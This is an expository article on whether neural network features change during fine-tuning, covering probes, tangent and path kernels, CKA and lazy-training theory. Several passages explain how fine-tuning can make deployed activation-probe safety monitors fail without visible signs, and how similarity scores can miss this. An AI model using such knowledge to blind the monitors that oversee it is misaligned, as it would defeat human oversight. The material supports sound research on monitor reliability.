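# Do neural network representations stay fixed during fine-tuning? Evidence on changing features and the limits of fixed-feature theories

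## What fine-tuning, features, probes and kernels are

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. It can turn a general language model into a chat assistant or a tool for summarising medical records. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. But much of the theory of fine-tuning, and many of the tools people use to inspect fine-tuned models, assume that the network converts each input into numerical features that stay fixed during fine-tuning, and that training only changes how much each feature affects the output.

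Suppose a company wants to know when messages to its language model contain personal data. An engineer collects a few hundred labelled messages, records the numbers that the model computes internally for each one, and trains a small classifier on those numbers. The classifier works well. The company later fine-tunes the model but leaves the classifier unchanged. The classifier still produces a score for every message, but nobody knows without testing it again whether the score still indicates personal data.

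Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this situation on two open-weight language models with four safety classifiers. Duan measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). After a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 43% of the combinations of model, classifier, layer and training run. Quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision, caused a drop that large in at most 3.3%. When Duan trained fresh classifiers on the updated models in a sample of 42 cases, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. So most of the information had survived, but in a form that the old classifier could no longer use. The old classifier's output did not reveal the failure, which Duan calls "invisible without remeasurement".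 Fine-tuning does not always cause this failure, though. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that classifiers from four base models kept nearly all their accuracy on the models that developers had fine-tuned from them.

### Weights, activations and ways of fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes its output in a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The resulting vector contains the layer's activations for that input and becomes the next layer's input. Language models use more elaborate layers, but the same terms apply. In the models Tsatsos studied, a layer's activations at one position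 in the text form a vector of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers.

To train a network, the developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change as each weight changed. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model's first and by far largest round of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and runs the same procedure on new data.

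Fine-tuning methods differ in which weights they train. Full fine-tuning trains all of them, so the change to the model has as many entries as the model itself, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion numbers for every new task. To avoid this, *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, training only B and A. A layer that used to compute W₀x now computes W₀x + BAx. A square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 addition to it needs about 98,000. On GPT-3, adapting only some of the matrices reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

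Although W₀ is frozen, the layer's output now includes the extra term, so the activations of that layer and the layers above it change. Features can therefore change even when few weights are trained.

The most conservative option trains only a new linear output layer and leaves all the pretrained layers unchanged, so the fixed-feature picture is true by construction. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) contrasts this with fine-tuning all the layers, which can adapt the pretrained features to the task.

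### Feature maps, probes and kernels

A feature map is any function φ that turns an input x into a vector φ(x). A linear model on that feature map multiplies each entry of φ(x) by a coefficient from w, sums the results and adds an offset b, giving w · φ(x) + b. Training changes only w and b.

A linear probe is a linear classifier whose feature map is the activations of one chosen layer. Alain and Bengio (2016) named probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because fitting a probe doesn't alter the network. In one of their experiments, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. A successful probe therefore shows that a linear classifier can recover the label from the activations, but not that training made the label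 recoverable or that the network uses it.

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that gives the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors, which measures how similar the inputs are in terms of those features. If inputs P and Q have feature vectors φ(P) = (3, 1) and φ(Q) = (1, 2), then K(P, Q) = 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. A probe with coefficients (1, −1) and no offset scores P at 2 and Q at −1, which puts them on opposite sides of zero.

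If fine-tuning swaps the two coordinates, P becomes (1, 3) and Q becomes (2, 1). The inner product is still 5 and both vectors keep their lengths, so the kernel is unchanged. The frozen probe, which is reused without refitting, now scores P at −2 and Q at 1 and gets both wrong. A refitted probe with coefficients (−1, 1) restores the original scores. Real updates are more complicated than a swap, but Duan found the same pattern. A claim that "the features changed" can therefore be true of the coordinates even when the kernel is the same.

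### The tangent kernel

When every weight moves, it is less obvious what a fixed feature map could be. Calculus supplies a candidate. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ, taking the output to be a single number, and write θ₀ for the weights at the start of fine-tuning. Then:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀)

K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

The first line is a first-order Taylor expansion, the straight-line approximation to the output as the weights change. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is of the output, not the loss, and contains one slope per weight, taken at the starting weights. On the right-hand side, training changes only θ − θ₀, which enters linearly. The expression is therefore a linear model with φ(x) as its feature vector, θ − θ₀ as its coefficients and the original network's output as its offset. The linearity is only in the weights, so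 the network may still be a highly nonlinear function of its input. The second line defines the feature map, and the third defines its kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the neural tangent kernel for networks that start from random weights. They proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, though it changes in a finite network. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the same definition to language models at their pretrained weights.

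A network with two weights is enough to show when the linear approximation becomes inaccurate. Let f(x; a, b) = abx, with both weights starting at 1. The tangent features of x are (x, x), and the kernel is 2xx′. If training moves both weights to 1.1, the true output is 1.21x and the linear model gives 1.2x, which is close. If training moves both to 2, the true output is 4x, but the linear model gives 3x. The gradient at these new weights is (2x, 2x), so the kernel there is 8xx′, four times the original.

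### What fixed features make possible

When the feature map is fixed, the usual losses are convex in the coefficients, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Alain and Bengio rely on this property for their probes. The same loss is generally highly non-convex as a function of all the network's weights.

With squared error, the best function has a closed form. It is a weighted sum of kernel values between the new input and the n training inputs, f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ), and solving one system of linear equations gives the n coefficients. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, use this form to bound the training error that fine-tuning will reach before running it. They also use the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues at the pretrained weights to predict how well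 LoRA will perform.

Fixed features also help with the harder problem of bounding error on new data. For a linear model, standard theory bounds the gap between training error and test error by roughly the length of the coefficient vector times the length of the largest feature vector, divided by √n. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. For tangent features, the coefficient vector is θ − θ₀, so its length is the distance the weights have moved. This offers an appealing explanation for a puzzle that Malladi and colleagues start from, namely why a model with a hundred million weights or more does not overfit when fine-tuned on a couple of dozen examples.

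Fixed features also make each training example's influence easy to calculate. Suppose training takes one gradient step on example xₜ with learning rate η, and let χₜ be the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output on that example. The output on any other input x then changes by about −ηχₜK(x, xₜ). In the earlier two-feature example, with the original vectors, a step on P with η = 0.1 and χ = −1 moves the probe's coefficients from (1, −1) to (1.3, −0.9). P's score rises by 1, which is 0.1 × K(P, P), and Q's rises by 0.5, which is 0.1 × K(P, Q). The slope χₜ has to be updated during training because it depends on the model's current error. Since the kernel stays fixed, a researcher could compute it once, on the pretrained model, and know which outputs each training example will change and how strongly relative to one another.

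All this rests on two assumptions, which Malladi and colleagues state separately. Linearization means each step changes the output by about the amount the current gradient predicts. Fixed features means the gradient itself stays close to its value before training, ∇f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀), at every step t. For a smooth network, linearization holds almost automatically if the steps are small enough, even if the gradient changes a lot over several thousand steps.

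The second assumption is harder to satisfy. If it fails, an example's influence depends on when it appears in training, and a kernel computed at the start becomes outdated. The bound on test error also no longer applies, because it requires a feature map chosen without using the training labels, and features that change during fine-tuning do so in response to those labels. Very wide layers, or a penalty that holds the weights near θ₀, can keep the gradient nearly fixed under suitable conditions, but ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee this.

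### Why monitoring and prediction depend on the answer

A developer about to fine-tune a model would like to know how the new data will affect the model's other behavior. For example, training on customer-service transcripts might weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. If the tangent features stayed fixed during training, the developer could estimate this effect beforehand from the kernel between the transcripts and a set of dangerous requests. If the features change, the developer has to fine-tune the model and test it.

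The stakes are more immediate for monitoring, because companies already run probes on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed against cyberattack misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Probes add little cost because the model already computes the activations they use. The paper's best probes performed about as well as a separate language model screening the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a production system that screens all traffic with a linear probe on the activations of its model Claude.

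With each new version of such a model, developers must choose between reusing the old probe and collecting labels to fit a new one. Reuse depends on what Tsatsos calls the "preserved-representation assumption", that the new model's internal representation is close enough to the old one's for the same linear classifier to work. The representation doesn't have to stay fixed in every direction, because a probe's score depends only on the part of the activation vector that lies along w. Activations can move a long way perpendicular to w without affecting the score, but a modest shift along w can ruin it.

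Sometimes fine-tuning is meant to change what the probe measures. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents to implant beliefs and habits, then applied truth probes fitted on the original model. On Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUC for telling real entities from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 when training started from the finished chat model. The model's own answers also shifted. The probability it gave to the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3% to 53%. Part of the fall in AUC therefore probably reflects a change in what the model treats as true. Part may come only from a rotation like the one in the two-feature example, and the frozen probe's score alone can't show how much each contributed. It would help to refit a probe inside the fine-tuned model, using plain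 factual statements that the documents didn't cover. If the new probe separated real from fictional entities as well as the old one did in the original model, a change in the probe's direction would be a likelier explanation than a change in belief.

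## What the feature map is when every weight is updated

When fine-tuning updates every weight, "the features" could mean at least four things: the activations of some layer, the tangent features at the starting weights, the tangent features at the current weights, or the path kernel, which adds up the tangent kernel over training. Fine-tuning can preserve the features in one of these senses while changing them in another.

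The earlier two-weight network, f(x) = v·w·x, shows this. The weight w turns the input into a hidden activation wx, and v turns that activation into the output. Both weights again start at 1, but the network now trains on a single example, x = 1 with target 3, under the squared loss ½(f − 3)². Equal weights have equal gradients here, so they grow together until their product is 3, at w = v ≈ 1.732.

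A second network has the same form, but starts with w = v = 10 and subtracts a constant 99 from the output. Its output at x = 1 is also 1 and must also reach 3. The product of the weights must therefore rise from 100 to 102, so both weights end at about 10.1. The rest of this section calls the two networks the small-weight and large-weight networks.

### Activations at the current weights

Activation features are well defined given a layer and, in a language model, a position in the text. Training changes them whenever it changes a weight below that layer. In the small-weight network, the hidden activation at x = 1 grows by 73%, from 1 to 1.732. In the large-weight network it grows by only 1%, although the output changes by the same amount in both networks.

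Throughout training, the output is exactly linear in the last hidden layer's activations, but updating every weight changes the feature map that produces them. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about the support vector machine, a classical linear classifier. If the activations stay fixed, training the output weights with the right loss is the same problem as fitting a support vector machine to those activations. When every weight is trained, the activations change, so the equivalence no longer holds.

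### Tangent features at the starting and current weights

The gradient of v·w·x with respect to (w, v) is (vx, wx). At the starting weights this is (x, x) for the small-weight network and (10x, 10x) for the large-weight one. Fine-tuning cannot change these features, because they come from weights saved before it began, but a linear model on them may still fail to predict the result of training. In the small-weight network each weight moves by 0.732, so the linear model predicts an output of 1 + 0.732 + 0.732 = 2.46, well short of the true 3. In the large-weight network each weight moves by about 0.0995 and the prediction is 2.99.

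Malladi and colleagues point out that computing this kernel for a language model requires choosing an output and an optimizer. For a sentiment task, the output could be the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in a blank, or the scores of a newly added classifier, and the two have different gradients. The usual kernel describes plain gradient descent, but people often train language models with the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's step using its past gradients. Early in training, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues therefore replaced one of the two gradient vectors in the kernel with its signs. The result depends on the order of the two inputs, whereas a true kernel gives the same value in either order, so they also tried a version that uses signs for both vectors.

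The tangent features at the current weights are equally well defined, but they change during training. At x = 1 the kernel K is w² + v², which goes from 2 to 6 in the small-weight network and from 200 to 204 in the large-weight one. This change affects how fast the network learns, because with very small steps the output f rises at a rate of K × (3 − f). When the small-weight network's output reaches 2, its kernel is 4, so the output is rising at a rate of 4, twice what the starting kernel would give.

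The current tangent features therefore always describe the next small step correctly, however much they have changed. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) states that the time derivative of the network is exactly a kernel machine, a weighted sum of kernel values between the input and the training examples. But nobody can compute the tangent features of later steps in advance, so this does not help predict where training will end.

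Activation features can also change when tangent features do not. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that in very wide networks whose tangent kernel stays constant, individual neurons barely change, but the combined change across the layer does not vanish.

### The path kernel

Adding up the tangent kernel over training gives an exact formula for the trained network. Suppose the total loss is a sum over training examples xᵢ, and let ℓ′ᵢ(t) be the slope of example i's loss with respect to the model's output on it at time t. In gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, the weights obey

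dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ; θₜ)

By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x; θₜ) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first line turns each product of gradients into a value of the current tangent kernel Kₜ:

df(x; θₜ)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

Integrating from the start of training to its end at time T gives

f(x; θ_T) − f(x; θ₀) = −∫₀ᵀ Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

This requires no assumptions about width or about whether the features stay fixed. The path kernel is the integral of Kₜ(x, x′) without the loss slopes. It is well defined for a given training run and stopping time, but only after the run has happened.

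Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, rearranged the identity to resemble an ordinary kernel machine. Multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel gives

f(x; θ_T) = Σᵢ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ) + b

where aᵢ is the average of −ℓ′ᵢ over training, weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ), and b is the initial model's output. Domingos drew a strong conclusion from this. On the usual view, deep learning discovers new representations of the data. Domingos argued that it instead relies on predefined features, the gradients of a predefined function, and that "all that gradient descent does is select features from this space".

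But the formula differs from an ordinary kernel machine, whose coefficients are the same for every test input. Here aᵢ depends on the test input x, because it is an average of −ℓ′ᵢ over training weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). Suppose −ℓ′ᵢ is 2 during the first half of training and 1 during the second, and each half lasts one unit of time. The kernel value with example i is 3 and then 1 for test input A, and 1 and then 3 for test input B. The path kernel is 4 for both, but example i raises the output on A by 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and on B by 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. Dividing by the path kernel gives a coefficient of 1.75 for A and 1.25 for B.

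Domingos acknowledged in a remark after the proof that the coefficients depend on x, and replied in the slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines* that they do so "only through kernels". That is true, but there is still no single set of coefficients for all inputs. Chen and colleagues objected that such a model can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine, and Courtois and colleagues called the dependence "difficult to interpret".

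*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) partly repairs Domingos's formula. Bell and colleagues use the strict definition of a kernel machine, in which coefficients may not depend on the test input, and describe the formula as an ensemble of kernel machines. For classifiers trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, ℓ′ᵢ is constant if the output is taken to be the log-probability of each class. The coefficients are then constant too, so the ensemble reduces to one kernel machine. The proof also requires the untrained model to give the same output for every input, which they arrange by setting the final layer's weights to zero. A pretrained language model that keeps its own output layer doesn't meet this condition. Its b is the whole pretrained model, and the formula describes only what fine-tuning added.

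The path kernel also differs from an ordinary kernel in a more basic way that the repair doesn't change. It depends on the training data and labels, because they determine the path the weights take during training. In an ordinary kernel machine, someone chooses the kernel first, and the labels then determine the coefficients. If the target in the small-weight network were 5 instead of 3, the tangent kernel would end at 10 instead of 6. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) reports small experiments in which the tangent kernel became organized by class during training.

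Domingos's claim about predefined features is also too broad to settle the question. The architecture fixes the set of gradients a network could ever have, but it also fixes the set of possible hidden activations. By this standard, no network learns a representation, not even one whose activation grows by 73%. The path kernel can be the same in networks whose tangent kernels change by very different amounts. If training stops when the output reaches 2.9, the path kernel between the training example and itself is ln 20, about 3.0, in both two-weight networks, although the tangent kernel has nearly tripled in one and risen by 2% in the other.

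The formula also applies beyond idealized training. Courtois and colleagues derive an error for finite steps on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. Bell and colleagues found that this error is significant at the step sizes used in practice, and they remove it by tracking how the test gradient changes within each step. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to training on random batches with several common optimizers, including Adam, where it holds for the average output with an error proportional to the learning rate. The formula holds whether or not training changes the features, so its holding is not evidence that they stayed fixed.

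### Three senses of "the same features"

Even for the activations of one layer, "the same" has at least three meanings. Two models have the same information at a layer if a probe refitted to each model works equally well on both. They have the same geometry if the inner product between any two inputs' activation vectors is equal in both models. They have the same coordinates if the activation vectors themselves match, so that a probe trained on one model works on the other without refitting.

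The table applies different changes to the inputs P and Q from the earlier example, with the same frozen probe.

| Change to the activations | P | Q | Inner product | Frozen probe's scores | Coefficients that give 2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 5 | 2, −1 | (1, −1) |
| Rotation by 90° | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 5 | −4, −3 | (1, 1) |
| Second entry multiplied by 10 | (3, 10) | (1, 20) | 203 | −7, −19 | (1, −0.1) |
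| P alone moved by (4, 4) | (7, 5) | (1, 2) | 17 | 2, −1 | (1, −1) |

The rotation, like the earlier swap of coordinates, preserves the information and the geometry but not the coordinates. The stretch preserves only the information. It narrows the angle between P and Q from 45° to about 14°, so two inputs that were clearly different now look similar. In the last row, P has moved a long way, but perpendicular to the probe's coefficients, so the scores are the same. A probe that still works is therefore evidence that its own direction is intact, but it is little evidence about the other directions.

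Researchers disagree about whether a stretch matters. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) present both sides in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The next layer's weights can exactly cancel any invertible linear change, so the network's output stays the same, which suggests that a comparison should ignore such changes. But gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so a feature's scale affects how later training uses it. A refitted probe that trains for a limited number of steps could miss information that a stretch has squeezed into a very small range. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related doubt about batch normalization, a common operation that rescales each neuron separately and alters how a network behaves, even though it is an invertible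 linear change.

In the small-weight network, doubling w and halving v doubles the activation and leaves the function unchanged. But the tangent kernel at x = 1 rises from 2 to 4.25, so the next small training step would change the output more than twice as much. Rescaling can also break a frozen probe that has a threshold. A probe that flags any hidden activation above 1.5 does not flag the input x = 1 before fine-tuning, when its activation is 1, but does afterwards, when it is 1.732.

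### Similarity indices

Researchers often use a single number, called a similarity index, to summarize how alike two sets of activations are. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys these indices and sorts them by the changes they ignore, from reordering the neurons up to any invertible linear map combined with a shift. By their rule, an index should ignore exactly the changes that the user considers immaterial. Someone who wants to reuse a probe trained on the old activations can ignore very little, because even reordering the neurons would break it.

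The most widely used index is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Run the same n inputs through both models, record one layer's activations from each as the rows of matrices X and Y, and subtract the average from every column. Kornblith and colleagues then compute

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the linear version, which nearly everyone uses. It is equivalent to making a table of inner products between all pairs of inputs in each model and taking the cosine between the two tables. A score of 1 means the tables match up to a constant factor.

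CKA therefore measures the geometry of activations. Rotating them or scaling them uniformly doesn't affect it, but stretching them unevenly does. For example, if four inputs have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), multiplying the second coordinate by 10 lowers their CKA with the originals from 1 to 0.71, even though a refitted probe can recover everything it could before.

An index that ignored every invertible linear change would avoid this, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that it would be useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. In that case, some linear map can turn any set of linearly independent activation vectors into any other, so the index cannot tell them apart. The layers in Tsatsos's language models have at least 3,584 neurons, so a comparison on 3,000 prompts could fail in this way. Refitted probes have a similar weakness. With so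 few prompts, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new prompts counts as evidence.

CKA can also be low when the features are intact for practical purposes. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy in which some points had moved far in one direction. They proved that CKA falls to a limit that is usually small, even if only one point moves. For one outlier among n inputs, the limit shrinks roughly as 1/n. Two classes can remain separable by the same boundary with the same margin after the move, so a frozen classifier keeps working even though such a low CKA would indicate an almost complete change in the representation.

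*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same function and whose layers match under a weaker test of alignment. Duplicated features and uneven scaling, among other things, lower the score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can rank all distances between inputs in the same order, and so agree on every input's nearest neighbours, yet fail a test based on CKA.

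CKA can also stay high when a representation has changed in ways that matter, and this error is more worrying for monitoring. Davari and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues, who removed the directions along which activations vary least. CKA barely changed, even when probes became significantly less accurate. If a safety probe relies on one of those directions, fine-tuning could ruin the probe while CKA stays close to 1.

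CKA ignores overall scale, so it also cannot distinguish the two networks with weights w and v. Each network has one hidden neuron, and training only multiplies its activation by a constant, so the CKA between activations before and after training is exactly 1 in both. The CKA between the tangent kernels before and after training is also 1, even in the network where the kernel tripled and sped up learning.

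### When new circuits use old activations

All these comparisons cover only the activations, not what the rest of the network does with them. Suppose one layer of a pretrained model represents four attributes of an email in separate directions: a request for money, urgency, an unknown sender and an invoice number. A later circuit, meaning a group of weights that performs one step of the computation, triggers a warning when the first three occur together. A researcher labels that combination "scam". Fine-tuning on a company's mail does not change the layer or the old circuit, but it adds a circuit that forwards the email to the accounts department when all four attributes occur together.

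It is hard to say whether the fine-tuned model contains the same scam feature. Nothing has changed at the layer that holds the attributes, so frozen probes work and CKA is 1. But the model now uses two combinations of those attributes instead of one. The old circuit uses the direction (1, 1, 1, 0) and the new one uses (1, 1, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.87, so a feature-matching tool might treat them as one. An audit that relied on such a match would miss that an urgent request for money from an unknown sender, with no invoice number, triggers the warning but is never forwarded.

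Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. The new circuit would therefore show up in the activations after it, so comparing more layers would locate the change. A researcher would still have to decide whether to call it a new feature or a new use of an old one.

The same thing can happen in the two-weight network. If w starts at 10 and v at 0.1, with nothing subtracted, the output at x = 1 is again 1, and the target is again 3. Because w is large, the gradient for v is a hundred times the gradient for w, so training mostly changes v. It triples to 0.3, while the hidden activation rises by only 0.04% and the tangent kernel by less than 0.2%. Comparing the activations or the kernel before and after training would show almost no change in the features, although the output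 now depends on the hidden activation three times as strongly.

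## Conditions under which fine-tuning provably keeps its features fixed

Fixed-feature theory requires fine-tuning to change a network's outputs while barely changing the gradients of those outputs. This happened in the large-weight network, whose output went from 1 to 3 while its tangent kernel rose by only 2%. Several theorems give conditions under which a larger network must behave the same way. They rely on very wide layers, a scaled-up output, a small starting error, a penalty on moving the weights, or a short training run. A developer can impose or measure some of these conditions, but others hold only in a limit that no real model reaches.

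### Very wide layers

Suppose a network adds up m copies of the two-weight network and multiplies the total by a constant α:

f(x) = α(v₁w₁x + v₂w₂x + … + vₘwₘx)

Every weight starts at 1 or −1. Half of the products vⱼwⱼ are 1 and the other half are −1, so the output starts at 0. Gradient descent with very small steps then has to raise the output to 1 at x = 1.

If α = 1/√m and there are 10,000 copies, each weight moves by only about 0.005, but the 10,000 small contributions to the output add up to 1. The gradient with respect to vⱼ is αwⱼx, which depends on a single weight, so it barely changes. The tangent kernel at x = 1 rises from 2 to 2.0001. With four copies, the weights move by 0.2 to 0.3 and the kernel rises by 12%. The infinite-width theorem of Jacot and colleagues rests on the same effect. As the layers widen, each unit's movement shrinks to zero, but together the movements still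 change the output.

Width alone does not keep the features fixed. If α = 1/m, the weights have to move by 0.36 to 0.55 and the kernel rises by 41%, however many copies there are. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give the general rule for networks with one hidden layer. If the units start at random with outputs that average zero, the features stay fixed in the limit as long as m × α grows without bound. That product is √m in the first case and 1 when α = 1/m. They call training "lazy" when the network stays close to its linear approximation throughout.

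Whether features stay fixed also depends on the optimizer. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, classified the ways in which initial weights and learning rates can scale with width. Under their assumptions, every stable infinite-width limit in which the network learns anything either keeps its features fixed or changes them, with nothing in between. With the default scaling in the software library PyTorch and the largest learning rate that keeps training stable, plain gradient descent keeps the features fixed, but Adam changes them. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* also derives infinite-width limits in which each layer's kernel adapts to the task. A model's size is therefore not evidence that its features stay fixed.

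A real model has a single width and a single set of learning rates, so nobody can check an infinite-width condition on it. The classical theorem also assumes random initial weights, so it does not directly cover fine-tuning.

### Scaling up the output

Chizat and colleagues showed that laziness does not depend on width at all. They compared two effects of a small gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the gradient of the output. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than the gradient changes. For squared error, this is guaranteed when the following number is far below 1:

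κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ × ‖∇²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖∇f(θ₀)‖²

Here f(θ₀) lists the starting outputs on the training inputs, y lists the targets, and ∇²f is the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. κ is 1 for the small-weight network and 0.01 for the large-weight network. Both start with the same error and second derivative, but the large-weight network's gradient is ten times as long, so its weights barely need to move.

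Multiplying the output by α multiplies the second derivative by α and the squared gradient by α², so κ shrinks by a factor of α if the starting error stays the same. Chizat and colleagues proved that when the starting output is zero, the weights move in proportion to 1/α over a fixed training time. The difference between the network's outputs and those of its linear approximation also shrinks as 1/α. For squared error, their bound on this difference grows with the square of the number of steps, so α could have to be four times as large to keep the same bound in a run twice as long.

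A pretrained model's output is not zero, which complicates this. If the model outputs 1 where the target is 3, multiplying the output by 10 turns an error of 2 into an error of 7. As α grows, the error grows with it and κ levels off above zero. The remedy is to scale only the change, by training

f(x; θ₀) + α(f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀))

The starting error then equals the original one, and κ again falls as 1/α. A developer could do this with any pretrained model by keeping a copy of the original, so the condition can hold in practice. But this is a modified training procedure, and ordinary fine-tuning has no such multiplier.

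Forcing a network to be lazy can also reduce its accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained two image classifiers from random weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With α at 10 million, test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for one network and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the other. The lazy networks reached only 61% and 55% on their own training images, because the linearized problem was badly conditioned and gradient descent made slow progress on it. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of slow training from that of inferior features. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) argues that infinite-width models perform poorly because the usual limits describe plain gradient descent, while the best finite networks use Adam. That cannot explain the CIFAR-10 gap, since Chizat and colleagues did not use Adam for either version. Pretrained gradients may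 also be much better features than random ones, so these results are weak evidence of how lazy fine-tuning would perform.

### Starting close to the answer

The starting error is a factor in κ, so a model that already does a task well needs only a small correction and may keep its features. Malladi and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about language models.

Their measure of error is χ, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output. If the model chooses between two words and gives the right one a probability of 0.9, χ has size 0.1 under the standard loss. Let χ_max be the largest such value on the fine-tuning data before training, and let n be the model's width. Their exact definition of kernel behavior states the two assumptions introduced earlier as limits, for a fixed number of steps t as n goes to infinity:

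- Linearization: (f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁)) / χ_max has the same limit as ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁) / χ_max.
- Fixed features: for every weight matrix, the squared length of the change in its gradient since the start, divided by the largest squared length of that gradient at the start, goes to 0.

The division by χ_max matters because the output changes themselves shrink to zero in this limit. Without it, the first part would hold trivially.

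Malladi and colleagues call a task "natural" if χ goes to zero on every example as the pretrained model gets wider. An infinitely wide model would then solve the task before any fine-tuning. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task shows kernel behavior, provided the network's outputs stay bounded as it widens and training can still change them. The theorem covers transformers and many other architectures.

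The main step of the proof is to treat a small error χ as a small learning rate. In plain gradient descent, each update is the product of the learning rate, χ and the gradient of the output. Shrinking χ as the model widens therefore gives the same updates as keeping χ at a normal size and shrinking the learning rate. Earlier results on infinite-width networks show that features stay fixed when the learning rate shrinks this way. The error also stays small throughout training, because each step changes the output by an amount proportional to χ.

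A network that multiplies its input by two trainable matrices U and W, followed by a fixed output layer, shows why this works. If one step changes the matrices by ΔU and ΔW, the change in the output is the sum of a term containing only ΔU, a term containing only ΔW, and a term containing their product. The first two are proportional to χ and make up the linear approximation. The product term is proportional to χ². During pretraining χ is typically around 1, so all three terms are of similar size and the linear approximation fails. If χ is 0.01, the product term is about a hundredth of the size of the others.

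The condition also explains why the form of the task matters. In the earlier sentiment task, adding a prompt such as "It was ___" after each film review turns the task into filling in a blank, which the model was trained to do in pretraining, and reuses the pretrained output layer. A wider model should fill in the blank better, so χ can plausibly go to zero as width grows. If the developer instead adds a new output layer with random weights, its initial predictions are unrelated to the reviews. They would be just as poor with an infinitely wide pretrained model, so χ does not go to zero.

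A researcher can check part of the condition without any training by measuring the average χ in two pretrained models of different widths and seeing whether it is smaller in the wider one. Malladi and colleagues compared two versions of the language model RoBERTa on nine tasks. The average was lower in the larger version on four tasks, higher on three and unchanged on two. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.56, so none was near zero. The larger version is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. Even a consistent decrease between two models would not show that χ falls to zero as width grows.

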